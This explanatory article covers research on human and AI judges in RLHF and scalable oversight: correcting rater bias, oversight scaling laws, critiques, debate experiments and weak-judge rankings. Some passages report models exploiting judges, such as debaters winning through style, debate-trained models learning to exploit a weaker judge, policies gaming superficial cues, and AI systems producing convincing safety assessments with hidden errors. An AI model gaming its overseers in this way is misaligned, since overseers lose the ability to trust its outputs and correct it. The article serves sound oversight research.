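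Adjusting for rater error during training can help if raters check the facts in some comparisons but not in others. The reward model can learn how much accuracy matters from the checked comparisons and give less weight to the rest, but the developer has to know which comparisons were checked.

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to cognitive biases. One of its examples is the Linda problem, in which people read about a woman concerned with social justice. Most then say she is more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller, which is impossible because every bank teller active in the movement is also a bank teller.

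A language model estimates the probability D that a bias influenced the rater's choice. Horter and colleagues then set the rationality parameter for that comparison to

k = σ(c · (θ − D))

where θ is a threshold and c controls how sharply k falls around it. A choice that looks biased gets a k near 0 and has little influence. If a rater resists the bias and gives the right answer to the same question, her choice keeps a higher k.

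The method works by giving wrong choices a lower k than right ones. Suppose three raters choose a biased answer and one chooses the correct one. If all four choices have k = 1, the biased answer gets the higher score. If the biased choices have k = 0.1 instead, the correct answer scores about 1.6 points higher. Lowering k for every answer to a question wouldn't work, because a lower k requires a larger score gap to fit the same choices. If 57% of raters choose the wrong medical answer, its fitted lead over the right answer is 0.28 with k = 1 and 2.8 with k = 0.1.

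Horter and colleagues tested the method on a dataset of about 29,000 questions covering 29 biases. They simulated the raters' choices, usually making the biased answer the more popular one. Before training, the language model gave the correct answer 42.4% of the time.

| Share of labels favouring the biased answer | Correct after training with k = 1 | Correct after training with adjusted k |
|---|---|---|
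| 1/2 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3/4 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5/6 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

When three-quarters of labels were biased, setting k to other fixed values or to random ones worked about as badly as setting it to 1. The adjusted method didn't significantly change the model's score on TruthfulQA, a separate test of truthfulness.

The large gains depended on how well the language model detected bias. For biases where it identified the more biased answer more than 85% of the time, the share of correct answers rose by over 80 percentage points. For the four biases where it was right less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most 1 point. The language model also needed 20 labelled examples of each bias to show where its judgements were systematically backwards. When most of the labels are wrong, training relies on the language model to determine which answer is right. The test therefore shows that a language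 model that detects bias accurately can correct for biased labels, but not how well this would work with real raters, whose biases may be harder to spot.

Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model reinterpret what people say they prefer risks paternalism, but they defend the practice for biases that psychologists have documented in long-running experiments. The case for correction is clear in the Linda problem, which has a right answer, but less clear when someone likes a reassuring tone, because a model that treats this as a bias may be discarding a real preference.

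### Mistake or preference?

Suppose raters choose a confident but wrong medical answer over a correct one 57% of the time because they can't check it. In a second population, raters know the answer is wrong but like its confident tone enough to choose it equally often. If the two populations also choose at the same rates on every other pair, their datasets are identical. A training method that uses only the comparisons must produce the same model from both, and that model can't be right for both populations. Collecting more answers, repeating questions or better estimating each rater's noise doesn't help if the results are also the same for both populations.

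Asking for rankings can solve the different problem of finding out which preferences exist in a mixed group. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), comparisons of two outputs can't identify the mixture when raters differ, and developers need rankings of at least three. For example, half of one group might rank three poems A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, while in another group all six possible rankings are equally common. Every pair splits evenly in both groups, but B is ranked first a third of the time in the second group and never in the other. Rankings still don't reveal a mistake that everyone makes, because it affects every ranking in the same way.

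The developer needs some other information to tell a mistake from a preference. She could show raters two answers that differ only in how confident they sound. This would measure how much a confident tone affects their choices, but not whether the effect is a mistake. To find that out, she could give some raters the relevant facts and more time, and see whether they still choose the confident answer. If they switch, the original choice was probably a mistake by their own standards. For medical claims, experts can also check the answers directly.

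A small number of reliable labels can help correct a bias if the developer knows which bias to look for. *CleanRM* (2026) combines a few clean labels with many noisy ones. In the medical example, well-informed raters would choose the correct answer 67% of the time, a gap of 0.7 in its favour, while ordinary raters' choices imply a gap of 0.3 the other way. The one-point difference is the bonus ordinary raters give for confidence. With 400 comparisons from well-informed raters, the developer could estimate the bonus with a standard error of about 0.1, then subtract it from the scores of other confident answers. This works only if the bonus is about the same size on other questions, and only if the developer already suspects that confidence affects the ratings. She would have to think of testing separately for other biases, such as a preference for answers that cite statistics.

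## What happens when outputs become too hard for people to compare?

A rater can quickly tell which of two poems about goldfish scans better. She may need a day to find the error in a long legal argument, and may never find it if she isn't a lawyer. The quality gap could be the same in both cases, so a curve that depends only on the gap would predict the same accuracy for both.

Difficulty affects her answer in two ways. It lowers k, because she perceives less of the difference in quality. It also makes her rely on what she can still perceive, such as fluency, which may favour the worse output. If the worse output is more persuasive by an amount b, her accuracy is

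σ(kΔ − b)

Suppose two legal answers have a quality gap of 2 and the worse one has a persuasive advantage of 0.5. The policy starts out equally likely to give either answer, and β = 0.1. The table shows what happens as the question gets harder and k falls.

| k | Accuracy | Fitted gap | Trained policy gives the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 1.5 | almost always |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.5 | 99.3% |
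| 0.25 | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 43% | −0.3 | 5% |
| 0 | 38% | −0.5 | 0.7% |

If neither answer were more persuasive, accuracy would never fall below 50%. At 50% the comparisons contain no information about quality, and below that the reward model gives the worse answer the higher score. Wen and colleagues' experiments suggest that the worse answer's persuasive advantage can also grow during training.

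Raters can have high overall accuracy and still be wrong more often than right on hard pairs. For example, if they are right on 90% of easy pairs and 40% of hard ones, and a fifth of pairs are hard, their overall accuracy is 80%. Training on their answers improves the policy on easy questions and makes it worse on hard ones. Reversing the labels on hard pairs would help, but the developer would have to know which pairs are hard. The models of rater knowledge described in the discussion of corrections require similar information.

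People perform close to chance on questions outside their expertise. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked 192 people two-option questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Without help, they were right 55% of the time.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that AI safety research contains many tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. They argue that AI systems doing this research could therefore produce convincing safety assessments with errors that nobody detects.

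### Rating the overseer and the system

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, replace the quality gap with a gap in ability. They treat oversight as a game between an overseer and a stronger system, and use the Elo formula from chess for the probability that the overseer wins:

P(overseer succeeds) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_system − E_overseer)/400))

Here E is each player's rating at this particular game. The formula is the Bradley–Terry model in different units, with 400 rating points equal to a score difference of 2.3. An overseer with the same rating as the system succeeds half the time, and one rated 400 points lower succeeds 9% of the time.

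A player's rating at the game depends on its general ability, g. Engels and colleagues assume a curve with three parts:

- E = E_low, if g is below g₁
- E = E_low + α(g − g₁), if g is between g₁ and g₂
- E = E_high, if g is above g₂

A player with general ability below g₁ is too weak to play the game at all, so small improvements make no difference. Above g₂, it already plays as well as anyone can, as adults do at noughts and crosses. Between these points, the slope α measures how much general ability improves its play.

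Suppose an overseer has a rating of 1000, and a system's rating rises from 800 to 1200 as its general ability rises from 1100 to 1500. The overseer succeeds 76% of the time against the weakest systems, 50% against systems with a general ability of 1300, and 24% against those at 1500. The success rate stays at 24% against even stronger systems, because their rating stays at 1200.

To fit the curves, Engels and colleagues had 15 language models play four games, including debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers and a third acts as judge. They used the win rates to estimate two ratings for each model, one as overseer and one as the system overseen. They then plotted these against the model's Chatbot Arena rating, their measure of general ability. To choose between a straight line and a line with plateaus, they used a criterion that penalises extra parameters. A simple counting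 game showed all three parts of the curve.

In debates about questions from TruthfulQA, more capable models were better judges but no better at misleading a judge. Results were similar on two other datasets, while performance in both roles changed little on a fourth. This is encouraging for debate because it suggests that a good judge can stay accurate as the debaters improve.

When the system is 400 points ahead in general ability, oversight is predicted to succeed 51.7% of the time in debate and 9.4% to 13.5% of the time in the other three games. These rates assume the best possible chain of oversight, in which each system oversees the next stronger one. The debate rate is almost no better than guessing, which would be right 50% of the time.

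Such extrapolations are doubtful for several reasons. The researchers' own summary, also called *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, gives Chatbot Arena ratings for 14 of the models. These span 274 points, from 1103 to 1377, so a gap of 400 lies outside the data. The predictions also assume that no rating reaches a plateau, although plateaus are central to the theory. Chatbot Arena ratings are based on people's preferences, which are only a rough measure of ability. No people acted as overseers, and nobody knows what rating a human judge would have.

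A single rating also can't show where a judge goes wrong. A judge who guesses on every question is right 50% of the time, and so is a judge who is always right on half of the questions and always wrong on the other half. A policy would learn nothing from the first judge's verdicts, but training on the second's would improve it on half of the questions and push it toward wrong answers on the rest.

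### Can a critique help?

A critique points out possible flaws in an output before the rater judges it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites studies by Saunders and colleagues (2022) and McAleese and colleagues (2024) in which critiques written by models helped people find flaws in summaries and code. The models sometimes described problems that didn't exist.

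A critique that the rater can check raises k because it shows her where to look. If she can't check it, she can only decide whether to trust it, and a persuasive false critique may lower her accuracy.

Elasky and colleagues found a similar distinction with language models as judges. A stronger model wrote a solution to a programming problem or visual puzzle and an argument for it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In some trials, a critic also gave reasons for agreeing or disagreeing with the solution. The researchers measured performance by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies correct and incorrect solutions.

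The critic raised macro-F1 by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of the five pairings of models, and made no difference in the other two. It helped when it was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and when the judge checked its claims. In the two pairings where it didn't help, judges checked solutions much less often when there was a critic, and treated its disagreement as evidence in itself. This explanation is tentative because there were only five pairings.

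In the three successful pairings, the share of incorrect solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. Further rounds of argument had no measurable effect, so a single critique gave almost all the benefit with less work.

### Trials with people

Recchia and colleagues let people question a language model about each problem for as long as they liked. They told participants that the model was right most of the time, and its own answers were right on three of each person's four questions. After these conversations, participants answered 69% of questions correctly, significantly less than the 75% they would have got by always accepting the model's answer. Another group, who first read the model's arguments for both options, answered 73% correctly.

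The difference between 69% and 73% was not statistically significant, but the arguments helped on the questions that the model got wrong. Those questions matter most for training. A judge who always accepts the model's answer is right 75% of the time, but she never catches a mistake, so training on her approval can't teach the model to avoid mistakes. However, people who read the arguments gave less accurate estimates of their own chances of being right.

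More time and information don't guarantee better judgement. In a second study, Recchia and colleagues asked people to check a model's long answers using online research. The participants became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones.

Debate gives the judge arguments for both answers and lets each side attack the other's arguments. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes the results of earlier experiments as mixed. Debate worked better than advice from a single expert when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. When the judge had the same information, debate wasn't consistently better than letting the judge answer alone.

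In their own experiments, 507 people judged claims about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, which had no information beyond what the judge had, apart from their own knowledge. For comparison, some participants instead questioned a single model that argued for one answer, which was equally likely to be right or wrong. The table shows the main results of both trials.

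| Trial and form of help | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Recchia and colleagues: conversation with a model | 55% | 69% |
| Recchia and colleagues: arguments for both answers, then conversation | 55% | 73% |
| Carro and colleagues: advice from one model | 51% | 49% |
| Carro and colleagues: debate | 41% | 58% |
| Carro and colleagues: debate, then a group vote weighted by confidence | 46% | 65% |

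The 55% in the first two rows is the average across both groups. Carro and colleagues' starting figures are low because they arranged for about half of their participants to begin with a false belief about the topic, so 41% is not a typical error rate. The improvement with debate was statistically significant (p = 0.028), but it is less clear that the final 58% is better than chance. The percentages suggest a group of about 90 people, which gives that figure a standard error of about 5 points.

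Voting gave the highest accuracy because most people were right after the debate, and the majority outvoted those who were wrong. Letting people discuss the debate with each other didn't raise their accuracy further.

People were also more accurate when they were confident. Across the debate and discussion groups, they were right 61% of the time after reading the debate, but 74% when they rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. A developer could give confident answers more weight in training, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists among its open research questions.

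The same debates gave mixed results with language models as judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though the fall was not statistically significant. When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a particular belief about the topic, debate slightly strengthened that belief. Its accuracy fell from 13% before the debate to 8% after it when the belief was false, and rose from 91% to 93% when the belief was true.

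Debaters can also win through style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used extra length, jargon, logical fallacies or repeated early impressions. These techniques moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not it was right. No single technique had a statistically significant effect.

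The shift is larger than the 7.6 points by which Carro and colleagues' debate judges beat chance. The tasks were different, so the two numbers can't simply be subtracted, but style could easily cancel a gain of this size. Liu and colleagues kept only the versions that had changed the verdict of at least one language model, which probably made the effect larger than it would be for average jargon. But training also selects for arguments that win, so a trained debater might find even more effective ones.

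None of these trials trained a model on people's verdicts. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trained models through debate, but with a weaker language model as judge. The judge's performance stayed stable, but the trained model's accuracy levelled off below that of a model trained on checkable answers. The researchers expect that, with current methods, models trained by debate will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict what debaters can do. They also warn that their judge and debaters were similar kinds of model, so people judging a far more capable system might fail in different ways.

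### What debate proofs assume about the judge

Mathematical arguments for debate depend on assumptions about how often, and where, the human judge is wrong. Geoffrey Irving of AISI examined these assumptions in a 2025 post, *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. The proofs start from an imaginary procedure that breaks a hard question into many smaller ones and asks people the smallest. The whole procedure has too many steps to run, so debate is a way to reach the same result while skipping most of them.

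Even with a proof that debate matches the full procedure, the answer is safe only if the procedure can cope with human error. Asking people the same question several times can reduce random error. If people are systematically wrong about a question, the procedure has to reach the answer through other questions, which Irving considers a demanding requirement.

He therefore looks for a protocol that works under the weaker assumption that people are wrong on at most a small share of questions, say 1%, and that nobody knows which ones. In the protocol, Alice argues that a claim is true and Bob argues that it is false. Bob may change the human answers to up to 1% of questions however he likes. If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that holds up under every such set of errors. An argument that depends on one answer fails because Bob can change that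 answer, but an argument with many independent lines of support may hold up.

Independent evidence can be hard to find. If ten experts learned the same mistake from one textbook, their agreement is only slightly better evidence than one expert's opinion. The post *automated alignment is harder than you think*, which accompanies Bowkis and colleagues' paper, says that debate and similar methods may fail because they lack a good way to combine such correlated evidence.

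Irving also raises the problem of how to define the 1%. People might be wrong on only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters could steer their arguments towards strange questions that fall mostly within that 1%. The judge could then be wrong in nearly every debate. A developer can see which questions the debaters raise, but still has to assume that people answer most of them correctly.

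Readers of the post raised the related objection that if Bob can change 1% of all possible answers, those might include every answer relevant to the claim under debate, so Alice could lose even when she is right. They also objected that it is unclear how to measure the share of wrong answers when nobody knows the right ones. One suggestion was to have larger teams of experts spend more time on some of the questions. Another was to increase Bob's allowance until the system stops making useful progress, then reduce it slightly. This second approach bases the allowance on how useful the system remains, so people's real error rate could still be higher than the allowance.

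### Can a weak judge still rank models?

A judge who can't answer a question may still be able to rank the models that answer it. Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, had language models compare pairs of answers to questions from five benchmarks, without showing them the correct answers. They fitted a Bradley–Terry score to each of the 10 to 27 models on a benchmark, then checked whether the scores put the models in the same order as their true accuracy.

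With gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, as judge, the ranking put 6% to 9% of model pairs in the wrong order on four of the benchmarks. The fifth, SimpleQA, consists of short factual questions, of which the judge itself could answer only 4.9% correctly. Its comparisons still put 80% of model pairs in the right order. When it marked each answer as right or wrong, the ranking put 62% of pairs in the right order. A random ranking would get 50%.

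Averaging many comparisons can show which model is better even when the judge is only slightly more accurate than chance. Suppose model A answers 60% of questions correctly and model B answers 40%, independently. Only A is right on 36% of questions, and only B is right on 16%. If the judge picks the correct answer on 55% of these questions and guesses when both models are right or both are wrong, A wins 51% of all comparisons. Ten thousand comparisons would probably show that A is better. But if the judge picks the correct answer only 45% of the time, A wins 49% and the ranking reverses.

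Training needs more than a correct ranking of models. A judge who is right about most medical questions but prefers wrong answers about drug doses could still rank two models correctly, because her errors are a small share of her judgements. But a policy trained on her comparisons would learn to give the wrong doses.

Remeli and Hardt also found that a superficial feature can help a judge favour the more accurate model, as long as nobody is exploiting it. In about 58% of comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong, yet the more accurate model still tended to win them. One reason was that less accurate models more often repeated themselves after finishing their answer, and judges disliked the repetition. On these pairs, adding repetition to one answer cut its chance of winning from 65% to 29%. A policy trained to win comparisons could stop repeating itself, which would raise its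 score without making it more accurate.

The researchers acknowledge that they didn't test models trained to win comparisons, and that their results cover only tasks with known answers. All the judges were language models, so the results don't show how well people would rank models on questions that people can't answer themselves. A ranking also doesn't show whether the best model is good.

### Who judges the outputs now?

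Elasky and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that training for work that is hard to check automatically, such as creative writing and designing scientific experiments, still relies substantially on labels from human experts, ratings from language models, or both. They cite 2025 reports by Moonshot AI and by Yang and colleagues but give no proportions, and the leading laboratories don't publish theirs.

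Each source of judgement has weaknesses. Human labels are expensive, and developers usually collect them before training, so the policy may later produce outputs unlike those the raters saw. Language models can rate new outputs during training, but their ratings can be poor and easy to exploit. Liu and colleagues point out that automatic checks can be incomplete. Such checks can accept a program that passes its tests but doesn't do what the user wanted.

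According to Elasky and colleagues, developers who try to make AI ratings more reliable often bring human experts back to write grading instructions or select data. An expert who writes instructions doesn't have to compare two long proofs. But if her instructions reward the wrong quality, the AI judge applies her mistake to every output it rates.

People and AI raters can also divide the work. For example, *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) assigned fact-checking cases according to the AI rater's confidence, which was a good guide to its accuracy. This leaves people with the cases that are difficult for the AI, which may be difficult for people too.
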